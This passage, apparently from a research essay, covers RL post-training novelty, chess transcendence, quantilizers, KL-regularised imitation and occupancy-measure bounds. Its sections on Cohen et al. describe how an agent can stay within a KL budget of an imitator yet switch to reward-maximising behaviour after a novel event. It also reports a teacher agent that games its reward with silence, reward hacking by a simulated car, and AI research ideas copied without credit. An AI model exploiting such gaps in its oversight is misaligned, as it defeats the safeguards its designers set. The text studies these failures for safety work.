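Later in 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied with ProRL, a much longer course of reinforcement learning. It penalized the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, but periodically reset the reference so that training could continue. They argued that prolonged training let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, then tested this claim. It gave ProRL's second version and its starting model thousands of attempts at many of the same questions, and compared the results question by question. The trained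 model solved 48 questions that the starting model did not, the starting model solved 175 that the trained model did not, and both solved another 2,388.

The results vary a lot by task. On a hard graph-coloring task, the trained model succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt, against 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the trained model scored 28% against 4% with one attempt, but 30% against 40% with 1,024. On a few puzzles, including a different graph-coloring task, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. ProRL expanded what the model could solve in some areas, but the model lost more than it gained overall.

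### New procedures from familiar steps

Gains were clearer in 2026 experiments where researchers controlled what the base model had learned. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built an artificial language with rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". They trained a small model on individual steps like these, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens, which was too few for the step-by-step solution to the harder problems.

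The base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning, the model solved some of them within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, turning "bae" directly into "a". Because the researchers knew every rule, they could verify that such shortcuts were valid and that the base model's training text contained only single steps. Without the token limit, the base model might have solved more of these problems the long way. The experiment therefore shows that the model acquired new procedures, but it is weaker evidence that the model acquired new answers.

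The same thing happened with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, which learned to simplify logical circuits. The researchers first taught it to remove one gate at a time. It then learned by reinforcement to remove several at once, and solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the original method, using 16 attempts each. The starting model had rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts each. Y exclusive-or Y is always false, so "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" can be simplified to "X". The trained model used this shortcut in seven of the nine circuits where it was useful, although nobody had demonstrated it and the training had never required it.

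Findings on competition mathematics have changed little since 2025. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a version of the same Qwen3-4B on 120 problems from the AIME, an American school competition. They also built a hybrid that generated text with the base model but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, which was about 4% of tokens.

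| Problems solved within | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead disappeared by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But how much the hybrid resembled the base model depended heavily on whether tokens or whole solutions were compared. Although 96% of its tokens came from the base model, its responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's and about twice as likely to be right, because each borrowed token changed everything the base model wrote after it. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered about a third of the improvement.

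Researchers have found the same split between tasks in image generation. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026), reinforcement learning barely changed pass@32 for drawing the right number or color of objects, which the base model could already do within 32 attempts for nearly every prompt. Among prompts about the relative positions of objects, there were 31 that the base model failed on all 32 attempts, and the trained model got these right 93% of the time.

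Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no single answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces whole solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it knows the steps but almost never combines them, training may teach it to do so, provided it succeeds often enough to get some reward. Qu found that small models that had mastered every step could still fail to improve when they never produced a complete solution, and that a modest number of worked examples combining the steps fixed this. Abdulsalam and colleagues' results fit this account. Most of their training problems were short enough to solve step by step, so the model could earn rewards on these before it attempted the longer ones.

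### One success in k attempts

The claim that a solution was "within the base model's range" is weaker than it sounds, because any base model can produce every string that fits in its output, unless the developers cut off the unlikely tokens. The model's last step turns its scores for all possible next tokens into probabilities, and the standard formula makes every probability positive. Every correct proof that fits in the output therefore has some chance of appearing, as does every string of gibberish. Yue and colleagues themselves point out that picking tokens uniformly at random would also find the right reasoning, given an astronomical number of attempts.

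Pass@k roughly measures how rare a success is. If a model usually needs about k attempts to solve a problem, its chance of success on each attempt is about 1 in k. At k = 1,024, that is the chance of getting ten heads in a row from a fair coin. An outcome this rare is possible for the base model but hardly typical of it.

Failure is similarly limited as evidence. If a model fails all k attempts, we can conclude with about 95% confidence only that its chance of success is below 3/k. For the picture prompts, 32 failures are compatible with a chance as high as 9%. For the letter-replacement problems, 1,024 failures lower the limit to about 0.3%. Qu concedes that no finite number of samples can distinguish an impossible solution from an extremely unlikely one.

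The estimate also applies to success in general, not to any particular solution. Wu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 1.24 when the base model scored another model's reasoning on some of the AIME problems it could solve. This text is very predictable, with an average probability of 81% per token. Even so, a 1,000-token passage with this perplexity has a probability of about 1 in 10^93. The base model would essentially never write that passage, though it might often write another that reaches the same answer. The pass@k metric avoids this problem by grouping all outputs that a checker accepts, much as people group sequences of coin tosses by the number of heads.

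Most of the dispute is therefore about how often a base model must succeed at a task before it counts as already having the ability. Both sides have shown cases where reinforcement learning takes a success that the base model would have once in hundreds or thousands of attempts and makes it routine. The ability is new by a standard that requires regular success, but not by one that counts a single success in 1,000 attempts. The experiments with invented rules also show that a model can reach routine success by combining familiar steps into a procedure that its training text never contained.

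### Better chess than the training games

A model can also exceed its reference without any reward. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models to predict the next character in written records of chess games. The records came from Lichess, a chess website, and contained only the moves and results. Each model learned only from games by players below a certain rating, then played 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

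| Highest-rated player in the training games | The model's best rating, approximately |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1500 |
| 1300 | 1500 |
| 1500 | no better than its players |

The first two models outplayed everyone they had learned from, but only at a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable move almost every time. They lost this advantage when they picked moves in proportion to their probabilities. The paper proves that this must happen in a simplified version of the problem, because a perfect imitator of a mixed group gets the group's average score, which cannot exceed the best score in the group.

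Choosing the most probable move works like a vote. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the rest make a dozen different mistakes, none shared by more than 10%. A model that imitates the group plays the best move 40% of the time, while one that always chooses the most popular move plays it every time. Weak players' errors cancel out if they differ. This probably explains why the third model failed, since the researchers found less variety in the moves from games between players rated up to 1500, who may share more of their mistakes.

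Each winning move was therefore ordinary, because it was the move weak players would make most often in that position, but playing such moves consistently was unusual. A game of only sound moves would be atypical in the same way as 100 heads from the biased coin. The real models were much less consistent than this. At the lowest temperature, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time, up from 23%, and most of its improvement came from a small number of positions. Edwin Zhang and colleagues state that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that an expert could not.

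In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for other ways a model can outperform the people behind its training text. They replaced chess with a network of facts about fictional people and places, and had simulated experts write about it. When 100 experts each got only 20% of the facts right but made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When experts shared misconceptions, voting no longer helped, but the model still did well if the experts wrote mostly about what they knew.

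The hardest test involved questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who composed a fictional opera and another where that composer was born, so only someone who had read both could say where the opera's composer was born. The model got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which answers were common, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. The answers appear nowhere in the training text, and none of its authors knew them. But they follow from the text, and we can't tell whether they still count as new ideas by looking for copied phrases or measuring probabilities.

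### Old ideas in new words

String matching misses paraphrases, which can change every phrase and keep the idea. For this reason, Merrill and colleagues call their measure a likely upper bound on novelty of meaning, since text that repeats a passage usually repeats its meaning. This is only a rule of thumb, because a familiar phrase can take on a new meaning in a new context, as the New Yorker examples show.

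Probability under a language model is also an unreliable measure of an idea's novelty. A model spreads the probability of an idea over every way of expressing it, so an old idea in an odd style can score as less typical than a new one in plain prose. A discovery may also differ from a common belief by a single word, such as "not", in which case nearly all of the sentence is predictable. Finding the probability of the idea itself would require deciding which phrasings express it and then adding up their probabilities.

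Earlier evaluations had asked experts to rate how novel AI-generated research ideas seemed. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 experts to act as plagiarism investigators and look for existing work that resembled 50 AI-generated research documents. The experts found that 24% of the documents either paraphrased earlier work, with methods that matched step for step, or borrowed substantially from it. The source papers' authors confirmed the matches. None of these documents credited its source, and automated plagiarism detectors missed them. The detectors also did badly when the researchers had a language model disguise existing ideas.

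The 24% is best read as a minimum for this sample. Finding the source of an idea shows that it is old, but failing to find one may only mean that the expert did not know where to look. The figure also depends on what the experts counted as a match. They would have flagged fewer documents if they had required the equations to agree, and many more if they had accepted the same general approach as a match, though that looser standard would also flag a good deal of respectable human research.

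## Human actions as the reference

A safety rule has to govern a system's actions as well as its writing, and the obvious reference for actions is what people do. People have taken most ordinary actions millions of times without causing a catastrophe, so a system that kept to such actions would share some of that track record. But the actions that make a powerful optimizer worth building are mostly ones that people rarely take.

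### Choosing at random from the best

A maximizer takes the available action with the highest expected utility. The quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016, starts from a base distribution, such as the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked ones that together hold a fraction q of the base probability, and samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions people might take.

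Suppose a charity asks for help raising money. The actions below are ordered from the most money raised to the least, and the figures for the person are invented.

| Action | Person | Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob a bank | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| Ask a rich friend | 0.9% | 9% | 0% |
| Write to past donors | 39% | 90% | 0% |
| Hold a bake sale | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The top tenth of the person's distribution contains the robbery, the friend and about a quarter of the letters. The quantilizer usually writes letters, which raises more money than a bake sale. It is ten times as likely as the person to rob a bank, but it still hardly ever does.

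The factor of ten is a general limit. If D(a) is the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes it, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Carey (2019) gives a short proof in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. The quantilizer sets the probability of the actions it drops to zero and divides the probability of each action it keeps by q, so that the total is 1. For an action on the border, like the letters, it keeps only part of the probability.

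A limit on expected cost follows directly. Let c(a) be the harm an action does, which is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a) = E_D[c] / q

If q is 0.01 and a person would take some harmful action with a probability of one in a million, the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. If the action would do $1 billion of damage, the expected damage per decision is $1,000 for the person and at most $100,000 for the quantilizer. A maximizer that ranked this action first would do the full $1 billion. Nobody has to know in advance which action is harmful, an advantage Yudkowsky also wanted from a conservative concept. But the limit applies to each decision separately, so a quantilizer that made 10,000 such decisions could take the harmful action once on average.

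The choice has to be random because this spreads the increase in probability over many actions, so none becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it would be for a person. Always taking the one action at the 99th percentile, which is good but not extreme, could exceed that limit. If a person would take that action only once in a million times, always taking it multiplies its probability by a million.

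The same limit applies to good actions. Suppose a researcher has a one-in-a-billion chance of trying the experiment that leads to some discovery. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10 million. To try the experiment half the time, it would need a q of at most two in a billion. The limit for the harmful action would then be 500, which gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1. So a quantilizer can safely do things that people do fairly often, but it can't reliably make a discovery that is less likely than the disasters it is supposed to avoid.

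Taylor's guarantee also assumes that whatever the utility function leaves out can only make an action worse. Carey examined what happens if it can also make an action better. Suppose half of a firm's usual deals have hidden side effects worth $1 million, and the other half have ones that cost $1 million. The average is zero, so the firm's record looks harmless. If the damaging deals also have the higher advertised profit, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only those, and its side effects cost $1 million per deal. The limit on cost still holds, because the firm's usual deals already did an average of $500,000 of damage each, which the good side effects concealed. Carey shows that the guarantee on overall performance weakens as the possible hidden benefits grow. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

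Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with misleading rewards, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. In one game, a simulated one-legged robot is supposed to hop forward but is rewarded for leaning forward, so a maximizer leans until it falls over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three games. For the hopping robot, imitating the top 1% of recordings also worked much better than imitating all of them, but in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of those two was pinball, the only game to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee is for an ideal quantilizer, and these learned from only a few hundred or a few thousand recordings.

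### Whose actions

The limit is a multiple of the base probability, so it is only as good as the base distribution. Suppose that one person in a million would respond to some task by releasing a self-copying program, but one in a thousand computer-security researchers would. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer's chance of doing so is at most one in 10,000 if the base distribution covers everyone, but could be as high as one in ten if it covers only the researchers. Yet someone who wanted help with computer security would naturally base it on the researchers.

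How common an action is also depends on how it is described. Emptying a pension fund is rare, even if it takes only one press of the Enter key, which is a common action. A base distribution over keystrokes would therefore permit things that a distribution over their consequences would not, which is one reason to compare states of the world instead of actions.

MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives an example where the base distribution works as intended. A system ordered to reduce cancer might make some other fatal disease more common, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. If this action is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer will probably avoid it. MIRI applies the same reasoning to the old objection that an agent seeking only a good enough result could get one by building a maximizer and letting it do the work. A quantilizer would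 seldom do this if people seldom do, but the protection would weaken if the base distribution were drawn from people who routinely hand their decisions to powerful software.

Someone also has to estimate the base distribution, and a very accurate estimate creates a problem, because a good enough model of one person in one situation might predict a single action with near certainty. If the model gives that action a probability of 99.9%, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 will take it at least 90% of the time, however good the alternatives are. A less accurate model would spread its probability more widely, but the extra spread would come from the model's errors, not from the person.

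One possible answer is to vary the person's starting conditions. People often fail to take an action because it didn't occur to them, rather than because they considered and rejected it. The designers could ask what the person would do if the options were in a different order, if the room were slightly warmer, or if a random sentence had just come to mind. The person might easily have taken any of the resulting actions. But choosing the variations then becomes part of choosing the reference, and some variations make the person's decisions worse. For example, changing the room's temperature is a bad idea if the person is deciding whether to wear a coat.

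Using a language model is a quicker way to get a base distribution. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, the alignment researcher Adam Jermyn imagines asking a model trained on human writing to continue a plan by "a good person" who wants to accomplish some task. Such a plan is unlikely to lead to world takeover, but also unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Asking for the plan of a good and "extremely capable" person could help with harder problems, but such people are rarer and their mistakes can do more damage. A brilliant biologist, for example, might invent something very useful that also makes an engineered pandemic more likely.

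Filtering the plans more strictly has a similar effect. If the system samples many plans and keeps the best, it may get one from a biologist more capable than any alive, or from a real biologist on the best day of their career. It may also get one from a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist, since human writing includes stories about deceptive AIs. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it becomes more powerful. A commenter replied that the proper comparison is with a maximizer, which seems right but incomplete. The effect of changing the prompt is harder to track than the effect of changing q. The formula shows that cutting q from 0.1 to 0.001 loosens the limit by a factor of 100. Adding the words "extremely capable" to the prompt leaves q and the formula unchanged but makes the base distribution riskier by an amount nobody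 has measured.

### Familiar steps in an unfamiliar plan

The examples so far treat each task as a single choice, but most tasks take many steps, and the limit can apply to each step or to the whole plan. If a quantilizer chooses from the top tenth of human actions at each of ten steps, each step can become ten times as likely as it would be for a person. The probability of a plan is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it, so the whole plan can become 10^10 times as likely.

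Suppose a trader has a one-in-ten chance of buying shares in a small company on any given day, independently of other days. The probability of buying on ten days in a row is one in 10 billion. If buying always ranks in the top tenth of actions, a quantilizer that chooses day by day with q = 0.1 is certain to buy on all ten days. No single purchase would look odd, but if the purchases continued, the quantilizer could end up controlling the company, which no human trader in its reference had ever tried to do.

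The designers could instead set a limit for the whole plan and divide it among the steps. To keep a ten-step plan within a factor of 100, the quantilizer must choose from the top 63% of actions at each step, since 0.63^10 is about 0.01. For a plan of 1,000 steps, it must choose from the top 99.5%, which is very close to imitation.

It could also sample complete plans and choose among those. Picking the best of 100 human plans makes any one plan at most 100 times more likely, because each sample has the base probability of producing it. This preserves the guarantee, but finding a plan that a person would produce once in 10 billion attempts takes about 10 billion samples. Choosing step by step finds such plans with far fewer samples because it doesn't limit how unusual the whole plan can be. MIRI mentions that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the same kind of accumulation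 can occur.

An unusual plan is not necessarily dangerous. Most careful people's lives would look extremely improbable as a sequence of daily choices, and so would a long proof made of standard steps. But a safety rule can check every step and still provide no information about where the steps lead.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

So far we have assumed that the base distribution accurately describes what people would do. In practice, a system has to learn it from examples, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this removes much of the protection. They consider an agent that maximizes a reward while staying close to a base policy, which is a trusted pattern of behaviour. Language model developers have commonly used this method, with a model that predicts human text as the base policy.

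The usual measure of closeness is KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the probabilities under the two policies. For an agent's policy π and a base policy β,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / β(a)]

An agent that always takes an action with a base probability of one in 22,000 has a divergence of about 10 nats, the unit when using natural logarithms. A quantilizer's divergence is at most log(1/q), which is 4.6 nats for q = 0.01, because it never multiplies an action's base probability by more than 1/q. If the base policy never takes some action, an agent with a finite divergence never takes it either.

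That last property disappears when the agent stays close to an imitation of people rather than to people themselves. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it is uncertain. KL(people‖imitator) is then only 0.01. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but takes the action 1% of the time, so its divergence from people is infinite. Both comparisons with the imitator divide by the imitator's probabilities, while the comparison with people divides by theirs, which are zero for this action, so the first two divergences can be small even when the third is not.

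Cohen and colleagues then show how an agent can use this uncertainty. Suppose a firm has watched an honest accountant for 20 years. One hypothesis is that the accountant is always honest. Another is that the accountant is honest until the office first floods, then transfers all the money abroad. If the office has never flooded, both hypotheses fit the observations equally well. A careful reasoner gives the second less weight because it takes slightly longer to state, but has no evidence that would reduce the weight further. A learner that keeps every such hypothesis must assign some probability to the theft on the day of the flood.

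In the paper, the imitator is an ideal Bayesian one, which considers every computable pattern of behaviour and gives more weight to patterns with shorter programs. Theorem 1 concerns an event E that has never happened before. When E happens, the agent can switch to a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward while staying close to the imitator, however the humans in the training data behaved. In symbols, let h be the history up to that moment, ξ the imitator, U the agent's utility function and v any target value below the best achievable. There is then a policy π that earns more than v and satisfies

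KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ(h))] / log 2

K is again the length of the shortest program, and ξ(h) is the probability that the imitator assigned to the history. The constant d covers the code for searching through policies and does not depend on the event or the length of the agent's life.

The proof generalizes the accountant example. For every pattern of behaviour the imitator considers, there is a twin that acts identically until E happens and pursues the reward afterwards. The twin's program is Δ bits longer, where Δ is at most the sum in the brackets, so the imitator's initial weight for the twin is at least 2^−Δ times its weight for the original. Both make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of training data from before then changes that ratio. When E happens, the agent follows the twin and incurs a one-time penalty of roughly Δ.

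More data helps only by including simple events that had not happened before. Once the office has flooded, the agent needs another event that has not happened yet, which may take longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

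A small enough budget could still stop the agent, because the theorem doesn't apply to budgets below its bound. But the budget has to cover the agent's whole life, for the same reason as the trader's did. Even 0.01 nats per action adds up to 10,000 nats over a million actions, which might well be enough to allow the switch.

The theorem also reverses an earlier conclusion about simplicity. A strange but simple policy, such as maximizing the reward from now on, would have a high randomness deficiency relative to human behaviour. But the ideal imitator gives extra probability to anything with a short program, so such a policy remains possible under it.

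Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance makes the problem worse, because total variation distance measures how much probability has moved from some actions to others without regard to how rare those actions were. With a limit of 1%, an agent could take the most extreme action available 1% of the time, even if no human ever would. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that are best according to the flawed reward, even if the agent models the people perfectly.

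The experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, both as the base policy and to play a student in a conversation. The agent played the teacher and earned a reward based on how positive each of the student's replies was. It had a budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The empty turns were so short that many of them fitted into one conversation. The teacher used most of its nats at the start, because after a few silent turns Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used very few.

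With 10 nats, the teacher managed this only part of the time, but it used almost the whole budget trying. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who kept responding to a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the human writers than from the model that had learned to imitate them. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better in about 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent.

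Spreading the same budget over a longer conversation didn't make the teacher more normal. Empty turns were about as frequent as in the shorter conversation with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the average divergence per token fell. The experiment supports the claim that switching to simple behaviour adds little divergence. It doesn't test whether the best policies for a reward are usually simple, and Cohen and colleagues accept that their systems were too weak to show the full failure.

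### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to change how the imitator handles uncertainty. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of its hypotheses, so an action gets some probability if any hypothesis allows it. A pessimistic imitator keeps only the hypotheses that are still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns.

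Suppose two hypotheses about a driver remain.

| Action | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Turn right | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Stop | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The last column adds up to only 80%. With the remaining 20%, the imitator chooses no action and asks a person for help.

If the true description of the driver is among the remaining hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the driver would, so it gives zero probability to actions the driver would never take. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the driver, which restores the protection lost in learning. The designers can make the true description as likely to remain as they want by keeping more hypotheses, but this also leads to more disagreement and more requests for help. Cohen and colleagues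 summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

An earlier result by Cohen and two other researchers limits how often the imitator has to ask for help. The sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking, over all time, is finite, so the probability must eventually become small. But the requests would tend to come in unfamiliar situations, where there has been no evidence to distinguish between the hypotheses. A delivery robot on a regular route might soon stop asking, while a system doing original research would constantly meet new situations, and the people it asked might not know the answer either.

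Nobody could run the ideal version, because it considers every computable hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for those hypotheses, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models might share the same blind spot. They also accept that any rule against radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves. They aim for a system that does somewhat better than people without causing a disaster.

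### Unfamiliar moves in Go and chess

Board games show how much we might lose by following a rule of this kind, because players have recorded their moves for centuries and the results are easy to score. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go. Its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators, and was exceptionally strong. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human making that move at one in 10,000.

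A quantilizer with that estimate as its base probability and q at 0.01 would have played the move at most 1% of the time. It would have played the move reliably only with q at about one in 10,000. But the move is ordinary under a different reference distribution. A player choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have made it with about 30 times the probability AlphaGo assigned to a human. The move was unusual only as a strong player's choice in that position.

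Human play then became more like the machines' play. Researchers replayed 300 years of human games and checked how often a program similar to AlphaGo's successor would have made the same moves. *Hybrid social learning* reports that agreement rose steeply after 2017, when such a program became publicly available. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until then, then improved by about two percentage points in less than two years. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, didn't improve significantly, which suggests that the program was responsible.

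Players also made new moves that they had not copied from the programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found in 2023 that after these programs arrived, more novel human decisions also tended to be better. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) cites their work as evidence that the programs encouraged players to experiment.

Beheim analyzed 118,348 games between humans, played from 1600 to 2024, and found that AI had caused only a modest and short-lived disruption in opening moves. This is compatible with the previous finding because the two use different levels of description. Beheim measured the diversity of openings mainly by the first two moves, which would not capture Move 37, and players may still start near the same corners even after a revolution in strategy.

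The human reference had also been changing long before AI. One standard opening of the 18th and 19th centuries has since died out. In another opening, a reply popular by the early 1990s disappeared from professional play soon after Go Seigen, one of the 20th century's strongest players, criticized it in 1996. Beheim notes that the reply had been winning a respectable share of games. A move can therefore become atypical because one respected person dislikes it. A system confined to human moves would also be allowed different moves in 1990, 2000 and 2020, which raises the separate problem of when to update the reference.

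Counting moves can't show whether a machine has ideas that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the program's internal activations, the numbers its neural network computes for each position. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. If z⁺ is the activation vector at some point in the preferred line and z⁻ the one at the same point in a worse line, they looked for a vector v with

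v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every point in the comparison, and chose the v with the smallest total of absolute values, which favors vectors with few nonzero entries. The result stands for something that the better plan has more of. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

To test for novelty, Schut and colleagues fed AlphaZero's network 17,184 positions, taken from its own games and from those of grandmasters, and measured how many independent directions each set of activations covered. As plain descriptions of the board, AlphaZero's positions covered fewer directions than the human ones. In two later layers of the network, including the one that feeds its choice of moves, AlphaZero's positions covered more. Schut and colleagues searched those layers for concepts and kept only the ones with information that the human games lacked.

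The novelty is relative to AlphaZero's representation of chess, so human ideas that its network represents poorly would be left out of the human reference. Grandmasters may also know things that seldom appear in their games. Schut and colleagues partly guarded against meaningless directions with a second filter that kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI program learn to play similar positions.

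In one of Schut and colleagues' examples, White's queen and rooks are near a weakened black king. Most players would capture a pawn or piece on that side of the board and press the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to its own first row to begin a slow regrouping on the other side. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to reorganize, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Any strong player is familiar with both retreating a queen and regrouping pieces. The researchers found that many of the concepts combined known ideas in this way, in positions where players following human principles would do something else.

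Finally, they taught the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve some positions, studied examples with AlphaZero's moves, and then tried other positions. Schut and colleagues report that all four improved, though they call the study preliminary, and four players are too few to show how widely the concepts could spread. Still, the grandmasters could learn these plans from a handful of examples, and a rule confining the system to what grandmasters already played would have left it little chance of showing them the plans.

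## World states as the reference

We can compare the states of the world a system brings about with the states that usually occur, instead of comparing its actions with what people do. The two comparisons can disagree. A long series of ordinary actions can produce an unprecedented state, and a treatment no doctor has tried can leave a patient in ordinary good health.

### Where a policy spends its time

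The standard tool for this comparison is the occupancy measure, the distribution of states, or of states and actions, that a policy visits over time. For a policy π, a state s and an action a, it is

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E_π[Σ γ^t 1(s_t = s, a_t = a)]

The sum runs over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2, … The term 1(…) equals 1 if the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1. Summing over the actions gives the occupancy measure for states alone.

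Suppose a cleaning robot works in a room with a vase. At each step it either moves carefully or rushes, and rushing always breaks the vase permanently. If the robot rushes with probability p at each step, the vase is intact for a share (1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − p)) of the discounted time, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, two robots compare as follows.

| Robot | Chance of rushing at each step | Time with vase intact | Time with vase broken |
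|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1% | 91% | 9% |
| New | 2% | 34% | 66% |

The robots' actions are nearly identical. The KL divergence between their choices is 0.04 nats while the vase is intact, and zero after it breaks if they then behave the same way. But the vase is usually intact while the trusted robot works and usually broken while the new one does.

### Proxies that work only in familiar states

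Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use occupancy measures to study reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the reward its designers wrote down (the proxy) but badly on what they wanted. For example, a designer who wants short commutes might reward high average speed, because in ordinary traffic higher speeds usually mean shorter commutes. In a simulator, a self-driving car trained on this proxy stopped permanently on an on-ramp. Traffic on the highway sped up because nobody was merging, while the cars stuck on the ramp never arrived.

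By their definition, a proxy is r-correlated with the true reward if the two have a correlation of r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the proxy and the true reward can disagree by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The base policy therefore provides both the reference distribution and the threshold for reward hacking.

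Their Theorem 5.1 limits how badly such a proxy can mislead. Let J(π, R) be the average true reward of a policy π, R̃ the proxy, β the base policy, and σ_R and σ_R̃ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

[J(π, R) − J(β, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) { [J(π, R̃) − J(β, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²(μ_π‖μ_β)) }

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new occupancy measure has moved from the old one:

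χ²(μ_π‖μ_β) = Σ (μ_π − μ_β)² / μ_β

The true improvement is at least the proxy improvement minus a penalty for visiting different states, all divided by r. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25, the penalty is 0.3 standard deviations. If the proxy then rises by 0.4 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least 0.125. If the proxy rises by 0.2, the bound is negative and the true reward may have fallen.

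The proof standardizes both rewards and considers the gap between the proxy and r times the true reward, where r is their correlation. Under the base policy, this gap has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a different occupancy measure can change the mean gap by at most the gap's standard deviation under the base policy times √χ². A stronger correlation makes this bound smaller, so the agent can move further from the base policy for the same penalty.

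The theorem doesn't cover policies that visit any state-action pair the base policy never visits. It also doesn't guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy beats the base policy on both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy makes the bound positive.

Chi-squared divergence penalizes visits to rare states much more heavily than KL divergence does. Suppose the base policy reaches some state one time in a million, and a new policy reaches it 1% of the time but otherwise behaves the same. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, while χ² is about 100.

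### Why penalizing actions is not enough

Almost no penalty on actions has a similar guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for every f-divergence, a family that includes KL and chi-squared, and for every increasing function of one. For each such penalty, they construct a world in which some policy improves the penalized score but lowers the true reward.

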